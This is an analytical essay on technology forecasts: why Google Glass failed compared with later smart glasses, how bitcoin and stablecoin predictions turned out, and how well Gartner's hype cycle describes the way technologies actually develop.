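We can test the usual explanations for Glass's failure against the later products, because some sold despite sharing its supposed faults and others failed without them.

Price was clearly an obstacle. IDC puts the average price of smart glasses in 2026 at $376, a quarter of what Glass cost. But cheaper glasses have failed too. In 2016 Snap, the company behind Snapchat, began selling camera sunglasses for $130. A year later it wrote off about $40 million, largely because it had made far too many. Facebook's first Ray-Bans with a camera cost $299 in 2021 and also sold poorly.

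The Ray-Ban name probably helped Meta sell smart glasses, but it wasn't enough until the glasses did more. In Omdia's *AI Glasses Market Poised to Hit 10 Million Units in 2026*, an analyst credits Meta's success to the name and to the shops of EssilorLuxottica, which owns the brand, and says that Glass lacked both. But those first Ray-Bans, from 2021, already had both, and were much the same shape and price as the 2023 model. The 2023 model had a better camera and better sound, and Meta soon added an assistant that could answer questions about whatever the wearer was looking at.

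The weak battery and display were real faults, and Meta dealt with them mostly by leaving the display out. That saved money and power and let the glasses pass for normal ones. Some buyers do want a display, though. In mainland China, where Meta has no direct presence, people buy display glasses in much larger proportions. Sales of self-contained display glasses there rose 116% in the third quarter of 2026, according to data from the research firm CINNO in 观点网's *CINNO·XResearch：三季度国内消费级AI/AR设备销量24.0万台 同比增长10%* (2026). They took 34% of the Chinese consumer market, against 22% for glasses without a display. Those shares are doubtful, because IDC counts far more display-less glasses in China than CINNO does, but both firms find that the Chinese market for display glasses has more than doubled in a year.

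Google Glass failed with consumers more because it lacked a use than because of its price or hardware. IHS analyst Theo Ahadome conceded in 2013 that "the utility of Google Glass is not readily apparent". He also warned that people would not value glasses they used only occasionally. A phone could do nearly everything Glass did, on a bigger and sharper screen. Glass was more useful to people with both hands busy, such as mechanics and surgeons, which is why the workplace versions outlived the consumer one by eight years. Ray-Ban Metas also do little that a phone can't, but they double as sunglasses and headphones, so their owners have a reason to wear them even when they have nothing to ask the assistant.

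The explanation people remember best is the camera. Strangers disliked being filmed, some bars refused entry to people wearing Glass, and wearers acquired the nickname "glassholes". Yet Meta's glasses also have a camera near the eye, and they have caused at least as much trouble:

- Constantin (2026), in *Smart glasses privacy reckoning*, reports that New York has banned smart glasses from all 1,240 of its courts.
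- Parvez (2026), in *Some places have already banned AI glasses*, adds schools and theatres to the list.
- More than 70 people have sued Meta, alleging that workers saw intimate footage of them, according to The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026). MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) describes the workers as paid reviewers abroad.
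- Germany's main consumer association announced legal action on 24 November because the glasses can record people unnoticed, as Geo News' *Meta, Ray-Ban face lawsuit in Germany over smart glasses* (2026) reports.

Sales of smart glasses are rising despite what Schoon (2026), in *As Android XR nears, smart glasses are only getting more popular*, describes as a "near-constant stream of backlash". Public hostility to cameras therefore can't by itself explain why Glass failed. Glass may have fared worse because everyone could see that a person was wearing it, so the wearer faced their disapproval. Ray-Ban Meta glasses are hard to tell from ordinary sunglasses, which is more comfortable for the wearer and worse for everyone else. A small light is supposed to show when they are recording, but Horne notes that users found they could cover it once recording had started. Meta has since made the light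 harder to tamper with. Courts and regulators could still stop people buying the glasses, even though public disapproval hasn't.

The last explanation is that Google sold a prototype as if it were a product. The Explorer Edition was a test version, but Google put it on sale to the public for $1,500, so any buyer could find its faults. This probably made the failure more embarrassing. But two improved versions for workplaces did not become large businesses either, and people would still have needed a reason to wear a finished Glass. Google never sold a finished consumer version, so nobody can be sure whether one would have succeeded.

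### Early or wrong?

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in May 2024 that the company had "sort of messed up on the timing" of Glass. He may be right, but his claim is as hard to refute as the promise that augmented reality will be huge one day. Calling a product early means something only if whoever says so names a date by which a later version will have succeeded, and if that version is the same in the respects that mattered and people use it for the same purpose.

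Glass fails the first test so far. Its defining part was the display, which is why IHS put one in its definition, but 96% of the AI glasses Counterpoint counted don't have one. These glasses look more like IHS's pessimistic case, in which smart glasses became wearable cameras. IHS correctly predicted the kind of product people would buy first if the apps disappointed, but not how many they would eventually buy.

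The record on use is mixed. IHS's optimistic case depended on glasses telling people things about their surroundings, and Meta's assistant now does some of that by voice. Most display glasses outside China serve another purpose. Omdia attributes almost all of their recent growth to models that plug into another device and serve mostly as a private screen for films and games. The closest successors to Glass are probably in China. 金融界's *IDC报告：2026年第二季度全球智能眼镜增长35.3%* (2026) reports that glasses with single-colour displays outsold full-colour ones there for the first time, with 51.2% of the market for display glasses. IDC links the growth to light models built around AI functions. These show a few lines of text in front of the eye, in a frame light enough to wear all day, which is close to what Google was offering in 2013.

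The 2013 forecasters deserve credit for giving dates, but the dates were wrong. Juniper's forecast of 10 million smart glasses a year by 2018 may come true in 2026, eight years late, if glasses without displays count. IDC expects 13.6 million of those this year. In March, Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market* (2026) reported that Omdia had raised its 2026 forecast for all AI glasses from 10 million to more than 15 million. Reaching that total would require shipments of nearly 11 million in the second half of the year.

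Glass was a bad product, and the forecasts for it were far too high. The broader idea, that millions of people would wear a computer in their glasses, was about ten years early. The narrower idea, that they would want a display in front of their eyes all day, is still unproven. Someone who believes in it could predict that companies will ship at least 10 million display glasses in 2030, excluding those that plug into another device. IDC forecasts 12.2 million for that year with plug-in glasses included, up from 3 million in 2026, but it counted only about half a million in the second quarter of 2026. If shipments in 2030 fall far short of the 10 million, it will no longer be reasonable to defend Glass's display as an early version of a good idea.

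## Has cryptocurrency done what its supporters or its critics predicted?

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs without a central bank. An unknown programmer or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design in 2008 and started the network in January 2009. Transactions are recorded in a chain of blocks called a blockchain, and thousands of computers each keep a copy. Every block contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can change an old entry without the other computers detecting it. Operators called miners compete to add the next block and earn new coins for it, with the total supply limited to 21 million. Nobody promises to buy a bitcoin back, so it is worth whatever the next buyer will pay. A stablecoin also runs on a blockchain, but its issuer tries to keep its value fixed, normally at one dollar, usually by holding dollar assets and offering to redeem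 the coins.

Arguments about cryptocurrency tend to mix up five predictions: that bitcoin's price will soar, that people will use it for everyday payments, that it will replace banks, that companies will keep their records on blockchains, and that cryptocurrencies will end up worthless. Supporters have been right that the price would rise, though rarely by the dates they gave. Critics have been right that bitcoin would not catch on for everyday payments.

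### Price targets and bad endings

| Forecaster | Date | Price then | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Draper | September 2014 | about $400 | $10,000 within three years | Came true two months late |
| John McAfee | July 2017 | about $2,200 | $500,000 within three years | About $9,000 |
| Jamie Dimon | September 2017 | about $4,200 | It will "eventually blow up", perhaps after reaching $20,000 | Nearly $20,000 that December, about $3,200 a year later, then new records |
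| Warren Buffett | January 2018 | about $14,500 | Cryptocurrencies "will come to a bad ending" | Wrong so far for bitcoin, right for many smaller coins |
| Tim Draper | April 2018 | about $8,000 | $250,000 by 2022 | About $16,500 at the end of 2022 |

Draper, a venture capitalist who had bought almost 30,000 bitcoins at a government auction, predicted in 2014 that the price would rise about 25-fold, and his timing was off by only two months. Anyone who trusted his next prediction in 2018 because of that success was badly misled, since his target was about 15 times too high. Denrell and Fang's work on extreme predictions would lead you to expect this.

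McAfee, who founded the antivirus company of that name, soon raised his target to $1 million by the end of 2020 and promised to eat part of his own body on television if he was wrong. Bitcoin ended that year at about $29,000. By then he had called the promise a ruse to bring in new users, so he may not have believed his forecast, even though it was specific enough to check.

Dimon, the chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase, called bitcoin a fraud and "worse than tulip bulbs". For a while he looked right, since anyone who sold on the day he spoke could have bought back more cheaply at the end of 2018. But he gave no deadline, so no later price can prove him wrong. (He said in January 2018 that he regretted the word "fraud".)

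Buffett didn't say when the bad ending would come either, but he did suggest a bet. He said he would gladly buy a five-year put option, a contract that pays out if the price falls, on every cryptocurrency. Five years later bitcoin stood at about $17,400, above its price when he spoke, so a put struck at that earlier price and payable only at the end would have earned nothing. XRP, one of the largest other coins, had lost about four-fifths of its value, and a put on it would have paid well. Since Buffett was talking about cryptocurrencies in general, he did better than his reputation among bitcoin's supporters suggests.

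Bitcoin's price has swung sharply over the past year. It passed $126,000 in October 2025 and had lost more than half of that by the following June, according to IANS's *Bitcoin plummets below $60,000 for first time since October 2024* (2026). One cause was a sale by Strategy, a company that exists largely to hold bitcoin. The Korea Times' *Bitcoin drops below $60,000 for first time since October 2024* (2026) reports that Strategy sold only 32 coins, worth about $2 million, but that its first sale in several years shook confidence. The price recovered to about $78,000 at the start of November, then fell to $59,818 on 2 December, a third lower than a year before, according to Hostetler's *Current price of Bitcoin for December 2, 2026* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Bitcoin price falls below $60,000 as AI stock sell-off hits crypto* (2026) connects the latest drop to falling AI shares, which weakens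 the case for buying bitcoin as protection against the stock market.

All the bitcoins in existence are worth about $1.2 trillion. Large investors adopted bitcoin later than its supporters hoped. Srinivasan (2015), in *Bitcoin (and Blockchain)*, expected a significant increase in institutional adoption that year, but US regulators did not approve exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin directly until January 2024. Investors have withdrawn more than $2.5 billion from those funds in 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitcoin Falls Below $60,000 for the First Time Since July* (2026).

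### What was bitcoin supposed to be for?

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and later a venture capital firm, made the most influential forecast about bitcoin's use. *Why Bitcoin Matters* (Andreessen, 2014) compared bitcoin to personal computers in 1975 and the internet in 1993. The New York Times, which published the essay, disclosed that his firm had put just under $50 million into bitcoin start-ups.

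Andreessen started from a real advance in computer science. Before bitcoin, strangers who wanted to exchange something valuable online needed a bank or broker to confirm that the sender hadn't already spent it. Bitcoin's network confirms this itself, so he expected fees to fall to almost nothing. Cards cost shops 2% to 3% of each sale, which is about half the profit of an electronics shop with a 5% margin. Migrant workers were sending home over $400 billion a year and sometimes losing 10% of it in fees. He also expected that people without bank accounts would get cheap financial services and that newspapers could charge a fraction of a cent for an article. He gave no dates for any of this beyond "the coming years".

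Krugman (2013) had raised the main objection three weeks earlier in *Bitcoin Is Evil*. Money has to be both a way to pay and a reasonably stable store of value, and he wrote that "it remains completely unclear why BitCoin should be a stable store of value" (quoted in Alpha Architect, 2013). He complained that when he asked technologists about this, they kept telling him how well bitcoin worked as a way to pay. *The Antisocial Network* (Krugman, 2013) had described the price more than tripling in under two weeks and then halving within hours. Krugman did not predict that bitcoin would go to zero. Supporters replied by passing around his line about the internet and the fax machine, according to Business Insider's *Tech People Are Passing Around This Paul Krugman Internet Quote*. The teasing was fair, but his old mistake about the internet has no bearing on whether a currency can work when its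 value halves within hours.

Andreessen's answer to volatility was that shops could convert their bitcoins into dollars at once. He also thought speculation helped, because a high price made large payments possible and so would make bitcoin useful sooner. But there is good reason to think speculation makes bitcoin less useful for payments. In 2010 the programmer Laszlo Hanyecz bought pizza with 10,000 bitcoins, which would now be worth about $600 million. People who know that story and expect the price to keep rising would rather keep their bitcoins and pay with something else.

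### How many people pay with it?

The US central bank asks about cryptocurrency in its yearly household survey. These are the shares of American adults in Federal Reserve's *Banking* (2026):

| Use in the past year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought or held it as an investment | 11% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| Bought something or made a payment | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
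| Sent money to friends or family | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If anything, these figures are too high, because the survey is online and may miss people who avoid new technology. A separate payments diary cited by the Federal Reserve found that 0.3% of Americans had paid with cryptocurrency in the past month, while 83% had paid with cash.

Cryptocurrency's limited use for payments looks worse against Andreessen's own comparison of bitcoin in 2014 to the internet in 1993. On that timeline, 2025 corresponds to 2004, when well over half of American adults were online. But the share who pay with cryptocurrency has stayed at 1% or 2% through a boom, a crash and another boom.

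He was right that people without bank accounts would be more interested. Six percent of them used cryptocurrency for transactions in 2025, compared with 2% of people with accounts. But that is still a small minority, and the proportion of adults without an account has not changed since 2021. Among everyone who paid or sent money this way, the most common main reason was that the recipient preferred it (26%), while only 14% said it was cheaper.

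Bitcoin payments cannot be reversed. Andreessen advertised this to shops as a benefit, since they would never lose a sale to a disputed card payment, but it has turned out to be a danger to their customers, because no bank can take the money back for a victim of fraud. In the survey, cryptocurrency featured in 9% of frauds that did not involve credit cards. Of the people who experienced cryptocurrency fraud, 65% lost money that they never recovered, about twice the figure for debit cards.

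### El Salvador's experiment

Americans may rarely use bitcoin simply because their cards already work, or because few other people use it. El Salvador unintentionally tested both explanations in September 2021, when it became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender. President Nayib Bukele had announced the plan to bitcoin enthusiasts at a conference in Miami, and the legislature passed the law in three hours, according to Phenomenal World's *Bitcoin under Bukele* (2025).

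Every business in El Salvador had to accept bitcoin. The government also released an app, Chivo Wallet, for holding and sending bitcoin and US dollars, the country's official currency since 2001. Anyone who downloaded it got $30 in bitcoin, almost four days' pay for a farm worker on the minimum wage. There was also a discount on petrol. Chivo charged no fees, while fees elsewhere could be high. In April 2021, a bitcoin transaction cost over $60, far too much for Andreessen's micropayments.

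For *Are Cryptocurrencies Currencies?* (2022), Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten had interviewers visit a nationally representative sample of 1,800 households in February 2022. A phone or internet survey would have missed the people least likely to use the Chivo app. They also examined Chivo's transactions, which are public on the blockchain.

Just over half of adults had tried to download Chivo, mostly for the $30 bonus. Forty percent of downloads came in the first month and almost none in 2022. Only a fifth of adults kept using the app after spending the bonus, and they used it mainly for dollars. The typical one of these users made no bitcoin payments in a month. They were disproportionately young, educated, male and already bank customers, although the policy was meant to help the poor and unbanked.

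Businesses were no keener, with about 20% accepting bitcoin despite the law and 11.4% having made any sales in it. Of the businesses with bitcoin sales, 88% converted the money into dollars. Andreessen had correctly said that shops could do this, but it didn't persuade many customers to pay in bitcoin. Digital wallets carried under 2% of remittances in early 2022, according to the country's central bank, although remittances were supposed to be one of the main benefits.

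Alvarez and colleagues conclude that worries about privacy were a key barrier. That is partly an interpretation, since people mostly told the interviewers that they preferred cash and did not trust or understand bitcoin. Fewer than one in ten gave its changing price as their main reason for not using it. This counts against Krugman's view, although the businesses that rushed to convert their takings behaved as he would have predicted. The study supports one part of Andreessen's theory. People whose friends and relatives had all downloaded Chivo were 25 percentage points more likely to try it than people with no friends or relatives who had, so there was a network effect, but it wasn't strong enough to bring bitcoin into wide use.

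Five months is a short trial, but adoption started fast and then stopped, whereas an S-curve starts slowly and then accelerates. In return for a $1.4 billion loan, the government later agreed to let businesses refuse bitcoin, accept taxes only in dollars, and withdraw from Chivo (IMF, 2024). Global Finance's *El Salvador Alters Bitcoin Policy* reports that legislators changed the law by 55 votes to 2 in January 2025, removing the word "currency" but keeping the term "legal tender". An economist quoted in the article says that term no longer means anything. A private company now runs the wallet, according to The Tico Times' *IMF Agrees to Unlock $140 Million for El Salvador After Bitcoin Reforms*.

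El Salvador's government kept its bitcoins, however. In 2025 they were worth nearly $550 million, or 15% of its foreign reserves, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Council considers that a serious risk. So El Salvador, much like Americans, ended up holding bitcoin rather than spending it.

### Blockchains inside companies

Some people who disliked bitcoin liked the blockchain, the ledger it runs on. "The blockchain is real," Dimon said in the same interview where he expressed regret for calling bitcoin a fraud. Around 2017, many companies announced plans to keep records on blockchains. Two of the most prominent projects ended within two weeks of each other in November 2022.

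The Australian stock exchange, ASX, said in 2017 that it would use blockchain-style technology to replace CHESS, the system that records who owns which shares. It planned to switch over by early 2021. After several delays and an outside review that found serious problems with the design, ASX abandoned the project and wrote off about A$250 million. It later chose conventional software. The shipping company Maersk and IBM developed TradeLens, a platform on which carriers, ports and customs offices could share documents. Maersk said the platform worked but that too few in the industry had joined to make it profitable.

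ASX's system couldn't do what it needed to do, and TradeLens didn't attract enough users, but neither project fit well with the reason for using a blockchain. A blockchain lets people keep a common record when they don't trust anyone to keep it for them. Investors already trusted ASX to keep their records. Maersk's competitors had good reason to want a neutral record-keeper, and a platform partly owned by Maersk was not an obvious choice.

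Not every such project has failed. By late 2024, JPMorgan's own blockchain payment system was handling over $2 billion a day, roughly 0.02% of the about $10 trillion the bank moved daily.

### Stablecoins and the banks

Stablecoins, which neither Andreessen nor Krugman discussed, are the part of cryptocurrency that has grown most as a means of payment. By late 2025 about $300 billion of them were in circulation, most issued by Tether and Circle. Transfers come to tens of trillions of dollars a year, a total that enthusiasts compare with those of the card networks. The comparison can mislead, as internet traffic figures could in the 1990s, because most transfers are traders moving money between exchanges or software trading automatically. The European Central Bank reported in November 2025 that stablecoins were involved in about 80% of trades on the main type of crypto exchange, and that ordinary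 small transfers made up only about 0.5% of stablecoin volume.

People also use stablecoins to save in dollars, pay foreign suppliers and send money home. These uses are growing, and even a few percent of a very large total can be a lot of money. But stablecoins succeed at payment because they have what Krugman said bitcoin lacked, a reason for their value to stay stable. Andreessen had expected bitcoin's network effect to make it very hard for any rival to displace.

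Stablecoins have not replaced banks either. Nakamoto wanted people to pay each other "without going through a financial institution", but a stablecoin's issuer is effectively a financial institution, and it keeps some of its reserves in banks. Silicon Valley Bank held $3.3 billion of Circle's reserves when it failed in March 2023, and Circle's stablecoin briefly fell below 90 cents.

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, ties the two systems together more closely. Stablecoin issuers in the United States must hold a dollar of cash, bank deposits, short-term government debt or similarly safe assets for every dollar of coins, publish their reserves monthly and pay no interest to holders. The law takes effect no later than January 2027. Supporters of cryptocurrency regard it as a victory, and it makes a ban very unlikely, but it also turns the most useful kind of cryptocurrency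 into a regulated form of the dollar.

### Why does the argument never end?

Supporters and critics were each partly right. Bitcoin is worth about 70 times what it was on the day Andreessen's essay appeared, despite several crashes, but it has not become a common way to pay for everyday things like groceries.

A rising price shows that buyers expect other people to pay more later. They might expect this because bitcoin is becoming useful, or simply because it has gone up before, and you can't tell which from the price alone. Bitcoin has so far made money for some investors while changing little, nearly the reverse of airlines, which in Buffett's account changed the world and made their investors nothing. Fewer people have profited from bitcoin than its price suggests, because people tend to buy when it is high. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks,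 estimated in 2022 that about three-quarters of people who had downloaded crypto trading apps since 2015 had probably lost money on bitcoin.

Bitcoin has lasted almost 18 years and recovered from every crash before the current one, so the critics who expected it to vanish quickly were wrong. But its survival proves less than supporters think, because many things survive without changing how people live. Supporters can also describe any slump as the low point of the hype cycle, after which recovery is supposedly due. Many supporters now say that bitcoin was never really about payments and is a kind of digital gold. That forecast may prove right, but it differs from Andreessen's and should be judged separately, starting from the date they made it.

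The evidence that Bitcoin is a good store of value is mixed. It has kept its value far better than the dollar over ten years, but far worse over many single years. In 2022, when American inflation reached 9%, Bitcoin lost more than 60% of its value.

The case for cryptocurrency is strongest in countries where the alternatives are terrible. Prices in Argentina more than tripled during 2023, and that December the government cut the official value of the peso by more than half in a day. An Argentine with a phone could hold stablecoins instead of pesos, without a foreign bank account or anyone's permission. Sending $200 abroad still costs more than 6% on average, by the World Bank's figures, and a stablecoin transfer can be much cheaper if the recipient can spend the coins or exchange them without a large fee. Surveys of Americans are little help in judging these benefits, and El Salvador's experiment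 is weaker evidence than it seems because its people already had dollars.

The best case against cryptocurrency is that most of the good it promised doesn't need a blockchain. In November 2020 Brazil's central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system that is free for individuals. More than 150 million people now use it, including many who had rarely made an electronic payment before. Bitcoin itself earns no income, so its holders as a group can take out only what later buyers put in, less what miners spend on electricity. But Pix wouldn't help an Argentine who wants to escape the peso, and critics who dismiss cryptocurrency entirely have to explain what that person should use instead.

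## Do new technologies really follow a hype cycle?

People who call a slump in bitcoin the low point before a recovery are borrowing from the hype cycle, a curve that rises steeply, collapses, then climbs more gently until it levels off. Jackie Fenn drew and named the curve in 1995, soon after joining Gartner, an American company that advises businesses on which technology to buy. It first appeared in a single research note, but clients kept asking when she would update it. Gartner has since placed nearly 2,000 technologies on charts of this shape, which it revises every year.

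The table follows Gartner's description of the five stages. The adoption figures come from *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, which Linden and Fenn (2003) wrote for clients.

| Stage | What happens | Share of likely users who have adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation trigger | A breakthrough attracts publicity, often before there is a usable product | None |
| Peak of inflated expectations | The press reports some successes, and many projects fail | Almost none |
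| Trough of disillusionment | Trials disappoint, interest fades and suppliers close or merge | Under 5% |
| Slope of enlightenment | Better products appear and people learn what the technology is good for | Under 5%, rising to about 30% |
| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption takes off | About 30% and rising |

Accounts differ on where the names came from. In *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams (2026) report that Fenn told them she had drawn on John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, whose hero sinks into the Slough of Despond but eventually reaches heaven. Her colleague Mark Raskino says in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* that she was reading *The Lord of the Rings*, whose hero also reaches his destination.

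Linden and Fenn wrote that the hype cycle sets the expectation that "most technologies will inevitably progress" through overenthusiasm and disillusionment. They reasoned that people respond to different technologies in the same way, so the same mistakes recur.

### Two curves on one axis

The line joins two curves that measure different things. The left part is a bell curve of excitement, which rises and falls with press coverage and gossip. The right part is an S-curve like the one for adoption, but it shows how well the technology performs. Linden and Fenn labelled the vertical axis "visibility", and later versions label it "expectations", but neither word describes how well a product works. Linden and Fenn acknowledged the join, writing that hype drives the first part of the line, while performance and adoption mostly drive the second.

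To see why this matters, call the excitement at time t h(t) and the usefulness p(t), and pretend that the two can be added:

y(t) = h(t) + p(t).

The line falls only while excitement drops faster than usefulness grows, and it climbs again only if usefulness keeps growing after the excitement has faded. So Fenn's shape appears when a technology becomes very useful, but late. If it becomes useful early, there is no trough, and if it never does, the line falls and stays down. All three kinds of technology can look the same on the way up, because excitement then accounts for nearly all of the line's height.

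### Who decides where the dots go?

Each technology is a dot on Gartner's curve, and analysts place the dots without a formula. Pollock and Williams, who study the technology industry at the University of Edinburgh, interviewed those analysts. Their book is the best account of how Gartner makes the charts. Its *Appendix Research Design and Methods* describes more than a decade of fieldwork and interviews.

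Analysts start with financial forecasts, briefings from suppliers, press coverage and conversations with clients. One mentioned "looking at Google Trends", which shows how often people search for a term. An analyst called a technology's final position on the chart a "judgment call". Each dot may have a different owner, so whoever compiles a chart has to collect opinions from dozens of colleagues, and one analyst said that as many as 400 people might play a part. An analyst who contributed four or five dots to a chart of about 25 described having to "haggle" over how near the bottom of the trough a technology belonged.

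Arguing with well-informed colleagues is a reasonable way to correct one person's enthusiasm, and the analysts know they need correcting. One admitted that people naturally think whatever they study is more advanced than it is. But the procedure produces agreement, not a measurement that an outsider could repeat to check the answer.

Gartner's hype cycle has also produced some large errors. Experienced analysts now tell new ones to "remember the smartphone", which one analyst gave as the great example of a technology whose importance Gartner may have missed. He couldn't remember for certain whether anybody had called it correctly, and he also misdated Nokia's N95 to around 2000, though it went on sale in 2007. Pollock and Williams take him to mean that the smartphone never appeared on the chart. Gerard, a system administrator and longstanding critic of cryptocurrency, reports that it appeared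 in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment, without ever having been at the peak. Either way, anyone who relied on the chart got no early warning of the most important consumer device of the next decade.

Errors in the other direction cost clients money. One analyst recalled complaints from companies that had bought a technology early because Gartner expected it to advance, but it then made little progress. Gartner's analysts are reluctant to correct such mistakes openly. "We never go backwards," one said, because moving a dot to the left would mean admitting an error. They do sometimes move dots back, as they did in 2024 with two kinds of AI service that they had moved forward in 2023. More often they leave the dot where it is and wait for the market to catch up.

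Dots also disappear from the chart because analysts introduced a three-year limit after finding that some "perennial favourites" had been taking up space for years. The limit makes room for newer ideas, but it makes the curve harder to test. Linden and Fenn expected a normal technology to take five to eight years to get from one end to the other, so the chart cannot follow it all the way.

### How often does the cycle happen?

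In 2016 Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, couldn't find a review of how Gartner's old hype cycle charts had turned out, so he wrote one. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016, reprinted in Machine Learning Times) covers the original chart from 1995 and the yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016, which included more than 200 technologies. His firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well." Few of the 200 technologies had moved through anything recognisable as a hype cycle, and more than 50 appeared in one year and never again. Most of the technologies that became important in those years were missing from the charts at the start.

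Speech recognition shows how much the timing can vary. According to Mullany, the 1995 chart showed it as almost finished. In 2003 Linden and Fenn placed it on the slope for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers. In 2014 it was the only technology to have reached the plateau (The Register, 2014).

One weakness of Mullany's review is that he decided with hindsight which technologies had been important. Another is that a technology that disappeared from the chart may have been renamed or moved to a more specialised one, so the 50 that appeared for only one year cannot all be counted as failures. Still, Gartner sells these forecasts and should be able to show that technologies usually progressed as it expected. Mullany's count gives little sign that they did.

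In August 2024, The Economist traced breakthrough technologies over time for an article about whether AI was losing its hype. It estimated that "perhaps a fifth" went from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread adoption, and that six in ten of those that fell into the trough never recovered.

About 20 in every 100 technologies complete the cycle, and about four in ten of those that fall into the trough climb out. If both figures describe the same technologies, about 50 in every 100 fall into the trough and 30 stay there. People either adopt the other 50 without a crash or never get very excited about them. These numbers are rough and depend on what counts as a breakthrough and as widespread adoption, but they would have to be very wrong for Fenn's curve to describe most technologies.

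Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's energy and utility charts from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they also counted news articles and online searches to see whether public interest had risen and fallen as the charts implied. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model.

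Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, returned to the same 46 technologies and again found that Gartner's reports placed them inconsistently on the cycle. Seven years is too short to follow a slow energy technology through a whole cycle, so neither study can show that the missing recoveries will never come. The inconsistent placement is a problem however long the technologies are followed. Dedehayir and Steinert still think researchers should look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries in the data, but without assuming that every technology has all three.

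### Success without a crash, and a crash without success

In 2014 Gartner put cloud computing, which means renting computer power over the internet, in the trough of disillusionment. Sales at Amazon's cloud business rose by about half that year, to $4.6 billion, and by about 70% the next. They passed $100 billion in 2024. Amazon did not publish its cloud sales until April 2015, so Gartner's analysts couldn't have used them for the 2014 chart. Some of their clients were no doubt disappointed with the cloud, but customers as a whole were buying more of it every year.

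Whether solar power went through a hype cycle depends on whether you measure share prices or installed panels. The world had about 40 gigawatts of solar panels in 2010 and more than 1,800 by the end of 2024, with no collapse in between. Yet well-known manufacturers went bankrupt, including Solyndra in 2011 and Q-Cells in 2012, partly because the price of panels was falling so fast. Investors in those companies went through a trough, while people who wanted panels for their roofs got them more cheaply.

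The internet raises the same difficulty. When technology shares crashed in 2000, about half of American adults were already online, although by Linden and Fenn's figures a technology in the trough should have reached fewer than 5% of its likely users. Fenn still regards the crash as a "really nice validation" of her curve, because a colleague had used it in 1999 to predict that the boom in online business would end badly. He deserves credit for that prediction, but someone who used the curve to judge the internet itself would have greatly underestimated how many people were online.

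Some technologies fall out of favor and don't recover. Around 2012 enthusiasts expected 3D printers, which build objects out of layers of plastic, to become ordinary household appliances. Stratasys, which made industrial printers, paid about $400 million for the home-printer company MakerBot in 2013. By the end of 2015 its rival 3D Systems had given up on home printers. Better and cheaper machines have since found a large market among hobbyists, but the expectation that every home would want one hasn't returned. 3D television is a clearer example. Manufacturers promoted it heavily from 2010, but most viewers disliked wearing the glasses, and the last big makers dropped it in 2017.

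### Can anything count against the curve?

Linden and Fenn had names for such cases. "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, skip the peak and the trough. "Long-fuse" ones, including email and the internet, take a decade or two. A "phoenix" repeatedly goes through enthusiasm and disappointment, as AI had by 2003. A "ghost" works but doesn't interest enough people, and an "extinct" technology disappears before it reaches the plateau.

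These are sensible observations, and they make the guide more honest than the drawing. The trouble is that between them they cover almost every possible outcome. If a technology succeeds without a crash, it was on the fast track. If it has been in the trough for 15 years, it may have a long fuse. By the standard of a resolvable forecast, the curve predicts something only if an analyst says beforehand which kind of technology this is, and that is hard to do. In 2003 Linden and Fenn listed video on demand among the ghosts. Netflix began streaming films four years later. (They had allowed that ghosts might return as part of something else.)

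Gerard objects that the chart leaves out failure. He writes that most new technologies fail, yet the line on the chart always recovers, so advocates of a failing technology can cite it as proof that success is coming. He finds this particularly silly at the bottom of the trough, "the moment when you don't have evidence" that the technology has any substance. He wrote the article because he was annoyed by how often blockchain's promoters made this argument.

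Gerard traces the drawing to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who observed that publicity for a technology peaks well before a company's computer department can use it. Fosdick's graph had a separate line for usefulness, and he wrote that only technologies "with a future" would follow the growth path that sellers promise. He wanted readers to identify these by looking for organisations that could say the technology had worked for them. Fenn kept the early peak but merged the two lines into one, and Gerard considers the result a garbled version of Fosdick's article.

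Gerard is a little unfair to Gartner. He presents its admission that some technologies die before the plateau as a feature of a 2018 edition, but Linden and Fenn had already described extinct technologies in 2003. He is right about the picture, though, which people usually put in their presentations without the list of exceptions.

### What can be said for it

Fenn defends the chart as a warning to buyers, and told Pollock and Williams that it began as "an adopter beware type of message". Companies were buying unproven products because everyone else was, and the curve gave a cautious manager something to show an excited boss. Linden and Fenn's main advice was not to adopt a technology just because it is fashionable, or ignore it just because it has gone out of fashion. That advice is good even if only a fifth of technologies follow the curve, because a buyer at the peak is at risk whether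 or not a recovery comes later.

The second half of the advice is easier to misuse. Another chapter of *After Hype*, *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, describes how the chart's message shifted from restraint towards treating the trough as a good moment to act. Acting then may be right for a company with a specific problem and a product that solves it. As a general rule, it makes sense only if recovery is likely, and The Economist estimates that recovery usually doesn't happen.

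Lee Rainie, who directed internet research at the Pew Research Center, defended the cycle differently. He granted that it is "not specifically based on data", but said that Gartner's judgements often match those of other elite observers. The charts are therefore probably a fair record of what well-informed people thought at the time. The agreement doesn't show that those people were right, because they read the same press and talk to the same suppliers. One of Gartner's own analysts questioned whether anybody had really assessed the smartphone correctly.

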